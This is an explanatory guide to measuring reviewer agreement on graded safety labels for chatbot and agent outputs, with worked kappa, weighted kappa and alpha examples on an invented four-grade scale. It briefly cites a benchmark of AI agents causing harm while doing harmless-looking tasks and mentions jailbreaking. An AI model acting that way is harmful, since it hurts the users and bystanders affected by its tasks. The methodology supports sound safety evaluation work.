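# Measuring and adjudicating reviewer agreement on graded safety labels for AI outputs

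## Graded safety labels and why agreement on them is measured

A graded safety label rates one AI output on a safety scale with more than two levels. The output may be a chatbot's answer or the log of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as writing text. The person who assigns the grade is a reviewer (papers also say rater, annotator or coder). Two reviewers often grade the same output differently, and measures of inter-rater agreement, which psychologists and physicians used long before chatbots existed, show how often this happens. These measures matter for safety labels because nobody can look up the correct grade, such as whether advice about mixing medicines was safe enough. People who build safety tools therefore rely on human judgement and compare the reviewers with one another.

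### Who grades outputs, and what for

Large developers hire many of their reviewers through contractors. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate by a woman who works with the raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026), citing an investigation by 404 Media, reported that some OpenAI projects had more than 10,000 contractors. These reviewers judge more than safety; some score whether a reply flatters the user too much. In safety tests, evaluators look at whether a model refuses a dangerous request, offers a safe alternative or produces something that could facilitate harm, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

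Research teams work on a much smaller scale. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Of these, 26 were about safety or jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards). The median number of reviewers was three among the papers that reported it. Among the papers that described their reviewers, half recruited domain experts, 31% recruited students, and in 13% the researchers did the grading themselves.

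One use of the grades is to train guard models, which are classifiers that flag harmful requests and answers. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained such a guard on 20,126 requests and answers, each with one of four labels: allow, warn, review or refuse. At larger scales, people can no longer do the labelling. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to assign five-level labels to 1.5 million items; human reviewers then audited 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct. Each human grade counts for more when people check the labels instead of assigning them. Older labels may also need to be redone. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled existing safety datasets in two phases, with human adjudication, the procedure that turns conflicting grades into one recorded decision.

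Developers and researchers also use human grades to score models, usually indirectly. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels on 236 responses, treated them as correct, and tested which automated judge (a language model or classifier that grades other models' outputs) matched them best. A judge with a separate list of criteria for every prompt agreed with the human labels on 95.34% of responses, compared with 87.29% for the same judge with a generic safety instruction. Li and colleagues then applied the criteria-based method to eleven models, whose rates of unsafe responses on the basic part of the test ranged from 2% to 33%. The ranking of these models therefore depends in part on the human labels for 236 responses. If the reviewers had shared a mistaken idea of where harm begins, the judge that best reproduced their mistake would have appeared the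 most accurate.

Ratings can be used to measure a system or to train it, and a company may claim only one of these uses. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relayed a Google spokesperson's statement that raters' feedback helps the company measure how well its systems work but does not directly affect its models. If so, bad ratings would give Google a wrong belief about its product without directly making the product worse.

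The last use is deciding what reaches a user. In the scheme of He and colleagues, an answer labeled "allow" goes out unchanged, "warn" calls for a safe revision, "review" calls for clarification or verification, and "refuse" stops the answer. Human reviewers cannot check every chatbot answer before it goes out, so a guard model trained on human grades will normally assign the grade at this point. Someone still has to decide how to treat a middle grade. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Li and colleagues tested, has a third label, "controversial", besides "safe" and "unsafe". Its guidelines allow a strict setting that counts controversial as unsafe and a lenient one that counts it as safe.

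### Four grades for a worked example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for household and health questions and has its reviewers sort outputs into four grades, from least to most worrying.

| Grade | Meaning | An output that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| helpful | answers the question; no safety concern | explains how to descale a kettle with vinegar |
| cautious | answers with limits or a warning | explains how to disinfect a sink with bleach and warns against mixing it with other cleaners |
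| suspect | possibly harmful; needs a further look | recommends combining two cleaning products whose ingredients the reviewer does not know |
| blocked | must not reach the user | helps a user who wants to hurt a flatmate to produce a toxic gas |

Reviewers grade the output, not the request that prompted it. Work by He and colleagues follows the same rule, so a safe refusal of a harmful request can be labeled "allow" because the refusal itself is fit to publish.

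### Reliability and validity

Comparing reviewers is informative only if their ratings are independent, meaning that each reviewer records a grade before seeing or discussing anyone else's. Observed agreement is the share of outputs to which two reviewers give the same grade. It is evidence of reliability, the extent to which independent reviewers with the same instructions would reproduce the labels. If a second team would have graded the outputs quite differently, the labels depend on who did the grading, and a guard model trained on them learns those reviewers' habits.

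Reviewers can easily lose their independence. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents do harm while carrying out harmless-looking tasks, had three human reviewers assess 300 agent runs, and pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average. But the reviewers received the automated judge's verdicts along with the runs, so some of that agreement may come from relying on the same verdict. There is some experimental support for this concern in a controlled study described by Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026. Crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make them faster, but raised their confidence and moved their choices towards the model's. The same model also scored higher when the researchers later tested it against those human answers.

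Contractors who secretly use AI create a worse form of the same problem, because nobody knows which grades are affected. Two reviewers who copy a grade from the same chatbot will probably agree, but their agreement is no evidence of how either would have judged the output. Carelessness can lower agreement instead, as when one contractor in the International Business Times account admitted to sometimes choosing at random. The effect of haste is harder to predict. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons".

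Ratings can be perfectly independent and still be wrong. Validity is how well the labels capture the safety property they are meant to capture, and reviewers can be entirely reliable without it. Tallam's example of five people with the same misunderstanding also applies to the four grades. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the chatbot what to take for a headache. The output recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. Under the company's instructions, an answer that could injure a user who follows it is at least suspect, even if it includes a warning. But all five reviewers have taken the instructions to mean that any answer with a warning is cautious, so each of them, working separately, records cautious. All ten pairs of reviewers match, so observed agreement is 100%, but all five grades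 are wrong, and a sixth reviewer from the same training session would probably have made the same mistake.

In the warfarin case the reviewers misread a sound rule, but reviewers can also follow a bad rule correctly. In another of Tallam's examples, a public-service chatbot explains correctly who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. The organisation could end this disagreement by telling both reviewers to check only the facts stated, but the citizen would still miss the deadline.

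James, drawing on earlier work in computational linguistics, argues that high agreement confirms only that reviewers are consistent, and that it can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Low agreement may also reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than poor work. A quality check that starts from disagreements can therefore miss errors that reviewers share and flag work that is sound. An auditor who opened only the disputed files, for example, would not see the warfarin answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, used AI models to propose labels and had experts concentrate on the cases where the models disagreed. The paper acknowledges that this kind of review can miss errors that all the models share.

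Most uses of the grades need a single answer per output, so someone has to set a reference label by vote, average or adjudication, and later users treat that label as correct. Papers often call it a gold label, which suggests more certainty than the procedure provides. For example, a majority vote among the five reviewers above would make "cautious" the reference label, with unanimous support. Research papers often don't show how much reviewers disagreed before a label was set. Mei and colleagues found that 46% of the papers they examined reported any agreement figure and around 30% described how they resolved disagreements, though the study gave credit for any mention at all. Mei and colleagues add that an agreement figure may be unnecessary where reviewers reached consensus by discussion.

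### Two reviewers and 200 outputs

Suppose reviewers A and B at the imaginary company independently grade the same 200 outputs. The numbers are invented. Each cell shows how many outputs received a given pair of grades. For example, the 12 in the top row is the number of outputs that A called helpful and B called cautious.

| Reviewer A ↓ / Reviewer B → | helpful | cautious | suspect | blocked | A's total |
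|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 120 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 134 |
| cautious | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 32 |
| suspect | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| blocked | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| **B's total** | 132 | 34 | 20 | 14 | 200 |

The matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Writing $P_o$ for observed agreement,

$$P_o = \frac{120 + 16 + 8 + 10}{200} = \frac{154}{200} = 0.77.$$

A and B agree on 77% of outputs. That is lower than the 93.3% for *BARC-Bench* and the 85.51% that He and colleagues report for their reviewers' first labels, but the three figures aren't directly comparable. The *BARC-Bench* reviewers made a yes-or-no judgment about whether the agent had taken at least one unsafe action. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time with two options, but only a quarter of the time with four grades.

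Chance also affects the agreement in the table. James warns that percentage agreement can overstate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the others. A used helpful 134 times and B used it 132 times, so they would have matched on many outputs without reading any of them. Of the 154 matches, 120 are outputs that both called helpful. On the remaining 80 outputs, where at least one reviewer chose another grade, they agreed only 34 times. Coefficients such as kappa try to correct for the matches expected by chance, which the raw 77% includes.

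Observed agreement also counts every disagreement as equally bad. Of the 46 outputs on which A and B differ, 42 are one step apart on the scale, four are two steps apart (helpful from one reviewer, suspect from the other), and none are three steps apart (helpful and blocked). How much this matters depends on what the company does with the grades. If it delivers helpful and cautious outputs and holds back the rest, 30 of the 46 disagreements have no effect, because both grades lead to the same decision. The other 16 affect whether a user sees the answer. If all 46 disagreements were between helpful and blocked, observed agreement would still be 77%, but every disagreement would affect delivery.

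The table also doesn't show whether A or B is right. The totals don't help, because the two use each grade at almost the same rate and neither looks stricter overall. If every output has exactly one correct grade, at least one of them must be wrong whenever they differ. At least 46 of their 400 grades are therefore wrong, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 354 in 400, or 88.5%. In general, the maximum is $(1 + P_o)/2$. Agreement doesn't set a minimum accuracy, because any or all of the 154 matches could be shared mistakes like the warfarin one. Perfect agreement would raise the maximum to 100%, but both reviewers could still be wrong about every output.

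## Whether the grades form one ordered scale

Saying that 42 of A and B's 46 disagreements are one step apart assumes that helpful, cautious, suspect and blocked form a single order. If they don't, neither "one step apart" nor a coefficient that gives larger steps more weight has a clear meaning.

### Nominal, ordinal and interval scales

A nominal scale has categories without an order, such as the type of hazard in an output (privacy, violence, fraud). Two reviewers either chose the same category or they didn't. An ordinal scale adds an order, as with mild, moderate and severe injuries, but doesn't specify how far apart the levels are. An interval scale also specifies the distances between levels, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as from 20°C to 30°C.

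Ordinal statistics therefore need an assumption that nominal ones do without. Write $d(x, y)$ for how serious it is when one reviewer records $x$ and the other records $y$. For any three grades in the order $a < b < c$, an ordinal statistic assumes that

$$d(a,c) \ge d(a,b) \quad \text{and} \quad d(a,c) \ge d(b,c).$$

If the grades form one ordered scale, a disagreement between helpful and suspect must be at least as serious as one between helpful and cautious. This is safe to assume if reviewers choose every grade by asking the same question, such as how much harm the output could do. It may fail if they ask one question when choosing cautious and another when choosing suspect.

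Averaging the grades also requires equal distances between them. Suppose the company codes its grades from 1 to 4, with helpful as 1, suspect as 3 and blocked as 4. An output graded helpful and blocked averages 2.5, and an output graded suspect twice averages 3, so the second looks worse. If the company codes blocked as 10 instead, the order of the grades stays the same, but the first output averages 5.5 and looks worse. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either coding.

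### What the four example grades describe

"Helpful" mostly describes usefulness, "cautious" describes the form of the answer, "suspect" describes what the reviewer doesn't know, and "blocked" is an instruction to the company. These often coincide, since the company should usually stop an answer that a reviewer finds plainly dangerous, but outputs for which they don't coincide are easy to find.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and the chatbot declines to answer. This output is harmless but useless, and no grade fits it. Reviewer A might record "helpful", because that is the grade for outputs with no safety concern, while Reviewer B records "cautious", because the answer is limited. The table would show a disagreement even though they agree about both the harm and the usefulness.

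The example of a "suspect" output, advice to combine two cleaning products, raises a different problem. A reviewer who is a chemist knows whether the mixture is dangerous and records "helpful" or "blocked" instead. "Suspect" is then a placeholder for one of the other grades and doesn't mark a medium amount of harm. When one reviewer records "suspect" and the other records "blocked", they may disagree about the danger, or one may know more.

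The table of 200 outputs can't distinguish these explanations. An ordered scale would produce disagreements between neighbouring grades, but the table would look the same if all 22 disagreements between helpful and cautious were about the form of the answer and all eight between suspect and blocked were about chemistry.

The company could reply that its grades are ordinal by definition because it orders them by how much they restrict an output: deliver it, deliver it with limits, hold it, stop it. This seems fine for deciding what reaches users, but reviewers would then be agreeing about how to handle outputs, and a rise in blocked outputs would not necessarily mean a rise in harm. An order can also suit one use and not another. *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022) puts replies that offer no information at the bottom of its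 risk scale, but notes that developers may want a system to give information in a medical emergency. The lowest-risk grade would then be the wrong one to aim for.

High agreement does not show that a scale has one dimension. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) graded replies to harmful programming requests with four labels: refusal, refusal with harmless information, answer with a warning, and full answer. Three of the researchers independently labelled 1,000 replies. With the labels weighted from 1 to 4 in order of harmfulness, their agreement was almost perfect (0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements arose because a labeller overlooked a brief warning in a long reply, or because the labellers differed on how helpful a reply had to be to count as harmless information rather than a refusal.

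That second dispute is about usefulness, although the scale is supposed to measure harm. Al-Kaswan and colleagues matched their labels to an older scheme in which a refusal is "unhelpful and harmless" and harmless information is "helpful and harmless". The step from 1 to 2 therefore changes only usefulness, yet the weights make it as large as the step from 2 to 3, where the model begins to help with the harmful request.

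### Allow, warn, review and refuse

He et al. built the JudiBench benchmark around the distinction between a known hazard and an unknown fact. Reviewers label a request "allow" when the rules permit ordinary help and "warn" when the rules permit help only with a warning or restriction. They choose "review" when a fact that decides whether the core help is allowed is missing, or when a rule explicitly requires verification. They choose "refuse" when a rule prohibits the help.

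Review means that the right label depends on a fact someone has yet to check, rather than marking a level of harm between warn and refuse. In the benchmark's opening example, a user asks where the lift is, and the accompanying image shows flames and smoke. The fire is visible, so the system should warn the user at once and give evacuation guidance. Recommending the fire extinguisher in the image calls for clarification first, because its label is illegible and the system can't tell which fires it is suitable for. The extinguisher advice isn't more harmful than directions to a lift in a burning building, and once someone has checked the extinguisher, the right safety label for the advice may turn out to be any of the other three.

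Review isn't entirely uniform either. The general rule reserves it for real ambiguity about evidence, intent, authorisation or which rule applies, and warns against turning uncertainty into an automatic refusal. But the health rule also requires review for an answer that makes a definitive dosing decision for an individual, even if the answer includes a disclaimer. A reviewer might therefore have to choose review with no doubt about what the answer contains.

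Two reviewers from a pool of five independently labelled each of 27,819 requests and answers. Before adjudication they agreed on 85.51%, with a kappa of 0.755. He and colleagues used unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements alike and so doesn't require the grades to be ordered.

They also report 90.99% agreement and a kappa of 0.817 "between *warn* and *review*", but these figures cover only the 5,748 cases in which both reviewers chose one of those two labels. Of all 4,032 disagreements, 518 were between warn and review. The other 3,514 involved allow or refuse, so the reported figures exclude them. At least one reviewer chose warn or review in 9,180 cases, and the two reviewers gave the same label in 5,230 of these, or 57%. So when both reviewers thought a case called for an intermediate label, they usually agreed on which one, but they agreed much less often that a case was intermediate.

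The disagreements also give a rough test of the order of the grades. The table counts steps first in the order allow, warn, review, refuse, and then with warn and review swapped.

| The two labels | Disagreements | Steps apart, listed order | Steps apart, warn and review exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow / warn | 1,468 | 1 | 2 |
| warn / refuse | 986 | 2 | 1 |
| allow / review | 697 | 2 | 1 |
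| warn / review | 518 | 1 | 1 |
| review / refuse | 281 | 1 | 2 |
| allow / refuse | 82 | 3 | 3 |

In the listed order, 2,267 disagreements (56%) are between adjacent grades, compared with 91% in the invented table for A and B. Swapping warn and review gives 2,201, so the counts provide little evidence for one order over the other.

Reviewers confused refuse with warn more often than with review, the opposite of what we would expect if review lay between warn and refuse. This is partly because warn was the more common label, but even allowing for that, the other reviewer chose refuse for 11% of warn labels and only 5% of review labels. Placing review between allow and warn has a similar problem, because the other reviewer chose allow for 16% of warn labels and 12% of review labels. Warn seems to lie between allow and refuse, with review outside that order. These counts are weaker evidence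 than the definitions, because they also depend on which cases the dataset contains and how clearly the rules separate each pair of labels.

### Middle grades in other safety datasets

Other safety datasets also have a middle grade, but they define it differently. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let reviewers label ambiguous conversations "Needs Caution" so that uncertain content would not unnecessarily count as unsafe. The other labels were "Safe" and a list of unordered hazard categories, such as violence and privacy. Developers who use these labels can choose whether to block Needs Caution cases. Agreement among reviewers was about 74%. For training, Ghosh and colleagues reduced the reviewers' labels to a majority vote between safe and unsafe, so their guard model was not trained on the middle grade.

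The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is "subject to disagreement across different applications". Users can count this label as safe or unsafe. A reviewer could be quite certain that the label applies. For example, instructions for growing cannabis at home might be acceptable to a company in one country and unacceptable to a company in another, even with no doubt about what the instructions contain. Someone has to choose a policy to resolve such a case, whereas more facts would resolve a review case in JudiBench.

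The Qwen Team's method for assigning the controversial label fits an ordered scale better than its definition of the label does. The team split the training data in half and, on each half, trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it was not trained on, and the team labelled an item controversial if the strict and loose predictions conflicted. These items lie roughly between a low threshold for harm and a high one. They may or may not be the items on which real companies' policies differ.

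There is some evidence that the grades overlap. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the largest version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 81.3 when it counted controversial prompts as safe and 68.8 when it counted them as unsafe. On the original Aegis dataset, it scored higher when it counted them as unsafe, with 91.4 against 76.0. The two datasets seem to have different boundaries between safe and unsafe, with many controversial prompts falling between those boundaries.

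The example company's suspect grade is closest to Needs Caution, since reviewers use both when they are unsure. If the company added outside data to its own, it could not treat controversial, Needs Caution and review as three names for medium harm.

### Separate questions, "cannot tell" and fewer grades

The most direct remedy is to ask about harm, usefulness and certainty separately. For the kettle refusal, A and B could both record "no harm" and "not useful", and their apparent disagreement would disappear. For the answer about cleaning products, a reviewer could record that it is useful and that the harm depends on the ingredients.

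Separate questions also show where reviewers disagree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users dispute their claims, had two people independently code 100 replies. Their kappa was 0.58 overall, 0.91 for whether the chatbot explicitly apologised, and 0.54 for the outcome of the disputed claim. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) coded compliance separately from the features of a refusal, and two of its authors reached kappas between 0.95 and 1 on 100 examples. This is encouraging, but hired reviewers are unlikely to know a scheme as well as its authors.

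A broad safety score appears to leave more room for interpretation than a narrow question. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from its automated pipeline with a human consensus on 400 records, chosen to include many borderline cases. Kappa was 0.567 for whether the model refused, 0.528 for whether it cooperated unsafely, and only 0.266 for a safety score from 0 to 4. These figures compare a pipeline with people, so they don't show how often two people would agree. Exact matches are also harder with five levels than with two, which explains some of the fall from about 77% agreement on the yes-or-no questions to 40% on the score.

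Judging risk remains difficult even when the scale is split into separate questions. JudiBench's reviewers also judged, for several aspects of each case, whether the aspect was relevant, whether there was evidence about it, and whether it posed a risk. They agreed on 93.30% of the relevance judgements, 91.40% of the evidence judgements and 84.80% of the risk judgements. Their agreement on risk was slightly lower than their agreement on the overall action, even though the risk figure covers only aspects that both reviewers had marked as relevant.

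Asking separate questions also has drawbacks. Three questions about 200 outputs would require 1,200 answers from A and B instead of 400. If they agreed on each question 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three for only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of outputs. The company would also lose its single ranking of outputs from least to most worrying, and would need a rule for turning three answers into a decision. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that reviewers who should have judged every harm category separately sometimes picked just one. For instance, they filed a conversation under financial harm and failed to mark it as non-violent crime as well. The example company could collect fewer than 1,200 answers by keeping the four grades and asking reviewers who choose suspect what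 they would need to know to decide.

Another option is to replace suspect with "cannot tell" and keep that answer off the scale, so that ignorance doesn't count as medium harm. But the company then learns nothing about the harm in those outputs and still has to decide what to do with them. Excluding these outputs can also make agreement look better than it is. One or both reviewers chose suspect for 32 of the 200 outputs. If they had answered "cannot tell" instead and the company had left those 32 out, A and B would agree on 146 of the remaining 168, or 87%. Observed agreement would be ten percentage points higher even though neither reviewer had changed their mind about any output.

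The share left out can be much larger than this. Abercrombie and Rieser kept irrelevant and nonsensical replies off their medical risk scale, which left 58% of the dialogues with one of their chatbots ungraded. A risk profile based only on the graded dialogues would cover less than half of that chatbot's dialogues.

Using fewer grades is the simplest change, and it nearly always raises observed agreement, because merging two grades removes every disagreement about which of the two applies. In JudiBench, for example, He and colleagues also group allow with warn (proceed) and review with refuse (withhold). This grouping would raise agreement on the reviewers' first labels from 85.51% to 91.8%, but kappa only from 0.755 to about 0.78, because chance agreement also rises.

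Reviewers can disagree often even with only two grades. For *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier for Singapore English, three workers labelled each of 11,997 texts and could answer "I Don't Know" if they didn't understand one. All three agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label only 52.9% of the time, which would mean about 69% agreement between pairs if every worker had chosen one of the two labels. In the medical study by Abercrombie and Rieser, moving from ordered grades to two classes raised alpha among crowdworkers from 0.52 to 0.66 for users' questions, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for the replies. These gains partly reflect an easier question, since the two classes recorded whether a text was medical, not how risky it was.

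The information lost by using fewer grades depends on which grades the company combines. Separating helpful from everything else would give A and B 87% agreement. Grouping helpful with cautious, and suspect with blocked, would give 92%, but the company could no longer tell an output that needs a specialist from one that it should stop immediately. Separating blocked from everything else would give 96%, but would hide the disagreements between A and B on all 16 outputs where they differ about whether the user should see the answer.

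## Calculating kappa, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all compare the disagreement between reviewers with the disagreement expected by chance. They differ in how they calculate chance disagreement and how heavily they weight each disagreement. For the same set of grades that A and B gave 200 outputs, those choices can change the result from 0.55 to 0.83.

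### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 for two people who sort the same items into unordered categories. To find chance agreement, suppose that A and B use each grade as often as they did before, but hand the grades out without reading anything. A called 67% of the outputs helpful and B called 66% of them helpful, so both would call the same output helpful 0.67 × 0.66 = 44.22% of the time. Adding the same product for cautious, suspect and blocked gives

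$$P_e = (0.67)(0.66) + (0.16)(0.17) + (0.10)(0.10) + (0.07)(0.07) = 0.4843.$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.77 - 0.4843}{1 - 0.4843} = \frac{0.2857}{0.5157} = 0.55.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the reviewers agreed as often as chance would predict, and a negative value means they agreed less often.

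Counting disagreements gives the same answer. A and B disagreed on 46 of the 200 outputs and would have disagreed on 103.14 (51.57%) by chance, so kappa is $1 - 46/103.14 = 0.55$. This form is easier to extend because each disagreement can have its own weight.

Kappa is undefined if both reviewers give one and the same grade to every output, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states the same condition for a weighted version of kappa, which is that the expected disagreement must be above zero. So if a company tests its reviewers on a batch of plainly harmless outputs, they may agree perfectly and leave the company unable to calculate kappa.

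Cohen's definition of chance agreement is one of several. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) illustrates three of them by imagining that each reviewer picks a grade by rolling a die. The die could be fair, with one side per grade, or loaded to match how often that reviewer uses each grade, or loaded to match how often all the reviewers together use each grade. Cohen's kappa uses the second. With the fair die, A and B would agree by chance only 25% of the time, and the coefficient (Bennett's S) would be $(0.77 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.69$.

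Modelling chance as a fair die makes S depend on how many grades are available, even if some are never used. If the company added a fifth grade that nobody used, chance agreement would fall to 20% and S would rise to 0.71. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) rejects S for this reason, arguing that a reliability measure should depend on the categories reviewers actually used, not on the ones listed in the instructions.

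Kappa also varies from sample to sample. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* corrected earlier formulas for its margin of error, which had mostly made it too wide. With the corrected formula, the 95% confidence interval for A and B runs from about 0.45 to 0.65. A sample of two hundred outputs is therefore large enough to show that A and B agree well beyond chance, but too small to distinguish a kappa of 0.50 from one of 0.60.

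### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between helpful and cautious as fully as one between helpful and blocked. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, let researchers give each kind of disagreement its own weight, so that more serious ones count for more. Write $v_{ij}$ for the cost when A records grade $i$ and B records grade $j$, with no cost if the grades match. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of outputs with that pair of grades, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce, then

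$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,e_{ij}}.$$

The numerator is the average penalty per output for A and B's actual labels, and the denominator is the average penalty expected by chance. As before, we get the chance shares by multiplying A's share for one label by B's share for another. For example, by chance A would call an output helpful and B would call it blocked $0.67 \times 0.07 = 4.69\%$ of the time, or 9.38 outputs in 200.

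The usual schemes base the penalty for a disagreement on the number of steps between the two grades, so they require only the counts at each distance.

| Steps apart | Outputs observed | Outputs expected by chance | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 53.30 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 31.22 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 18.62 | 0 |

Linear weights charge 1, 2 and 3 for disagreements of one, two and three steps. The observed cost is $(42 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/200 = 0.25$ and the expected cost is $(53.30 \times 1 + 31.22 \times 2 + 18.62 \times 3)/200 = 0.858$, so

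$$\kappa_{\text{linear}} = 1 - \frac{0.25}{0.858} = 0.71.$$

Quadratic weights square the number of steps and charge 1, 4 and 9. The observed cost rises a little, to $(42 \times 1 + 4 \times 4)/200 = 0.29$, but the expected cost doubles, to $(53.30 \times 1 + 31.22 \times 4 + 18.62 \times 9)/200 = 1.7288$. The result is

$$\kappa_{\text{quadratic}} = 1 - \frac{0.29}{1.7288} = 0.83.$$

Some papers divide the disagreement weights by the largest one. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015), for instance, divides the squared distance by the square of the maximum distance, which is 9 for four grades. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so kappa stays the same.

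All three calculations use the same labels from A and B, who disagree on 46 outputs. Kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.71 to 0.83 only because the weights given to disagreements changed, so the company has learned nothing new about those outputs.

Kappa rose because steeper weights put more emphasis on large disagreements, which A and B had much less often than chance would predict. They had 79% of the one-step disagreements expected by chance, 13% of the two-step disagreements, and no three-step disagreements.

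Quadratic weights often give a higher kappa than linear weights. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (van Oest, 2022) cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which quadratic weights gave the higher kappa in 19. In the worked example by Vanbelle and colleagues, two experts classified 33 recordings of babies' heart rates during birth as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one category apart on the other ten. Their kappa was 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* compares patients' ratings with physical therapists' on a five-point scale, and reports a linear kappa of 0.58 and a quadratic kappa of 0.74 for the same data.

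But weights can also lower kappa. Suppose all 46 disagreements had been between helpful and blocked, with A stricter in 23 and B stricter in 23, and the 154 matches were unchanged. Observed agreement would still be 77%, and unweighted kappa would be 0.49. Linear weights would lower it to 0.32 and quadratic weights to 0.20. A weighted kappa well above the unweighted one is therefore evidence that the reviewers mostly avoided large disagreements.

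### Linear or quadratic weights

*Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) gives the mathematical interpretations of linear and quadratic weights as the main reason for using them. With linear weights, kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from every way of cutting the scale into two adjacent groups. Four grades allow three cuts. A and B have a kappa of 0.71 for helpful against everything else, 0.72 for helpful and cautious against suspect and blocked, and 0.69 for blocked against everything else. Each cut is weighted in proportion to the disagreement expected there by chance. The weights here are 52%, 33% and 15%, which give an average of 0.71. It is reassuring that A and B have similar kappas at all three cuts. Another pair with kappas of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.74 at the same cuts could have almost the same average while often disagreeing about what the user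 should see.

Quadratic kappa approximates an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in the grades that comes from real differences between outputs. This is useful to anyone who plans to treat the grades as numbers, for example by averaging them. This interpretation requires equal steps between the grades, which the example scale doesn't clearly have.

Squaring the distance also gives small disagreements little weight relative to large ones. The four outputs on which A and B are two steps apart count as much as 16 one-step disagreements. If the two reviewers had instead disagreed on 58 outputs, always by one step, the mean squared distance would still be 0.29. With the same totals for each grade, quadratic kappa would still be 0.83, although observed agreement would have dropped from 77% to 71%.

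*Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) urges caution with quadratic weights because they distort the distances between categories. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* cites a recommendation to use linear weights when a study reports a single figure, while *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both. Vanbelle and colleagues base the choice on the research question, using linear weights to assess how close reviewers' grades are and quadratic weights to assess how well the grades distinguish between the things graded.

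Their distinction seems the most useful of these recommendations. It favours linear weights for the example company, which mainly wants to know how far apart its reviewers are. Vanbelle and colleagues also advise reporting a figure that isn't corrected for chance, such as the average distance between grades. For A and B this is the 0.25 from the linear calculation, which means their grades are a quarter of a step apart on average. That is 29% of the distance that chance would produce.

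### Weights chosen for a purpose

A company can weight disagreements by something other than the number of steps between labels. If the example company delivers helpful and cautious outputs and holds back the rest, it might decide that disagreements affecting whether an output is delivered are four times as bad as any others. It would then give those disagreements a weight of 4 and all other disagreements a weight of 1.

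Of A and B's 46 disagreements, 16 cross the line and 30 do not. Chance would produce 56.44 disagreements across the line and 46.70 elsewhere. The weighted kappa is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{(16 \times 4 + 30 \times 1)/200}{(56.44 \times 4 + 46.70 \times 1)/200} = 1 - \frac{0.47}{1.3623} = 0.65.$$

This is lower than the linear and quadratic results, mainly because each of the 12 disagreements between cautious and suspect now carries a penalty of 4. Weights based on the number of steps between labels give these disagreements the smallest penalty, the same as a disagreement between helpful and cautious that no user would notice.

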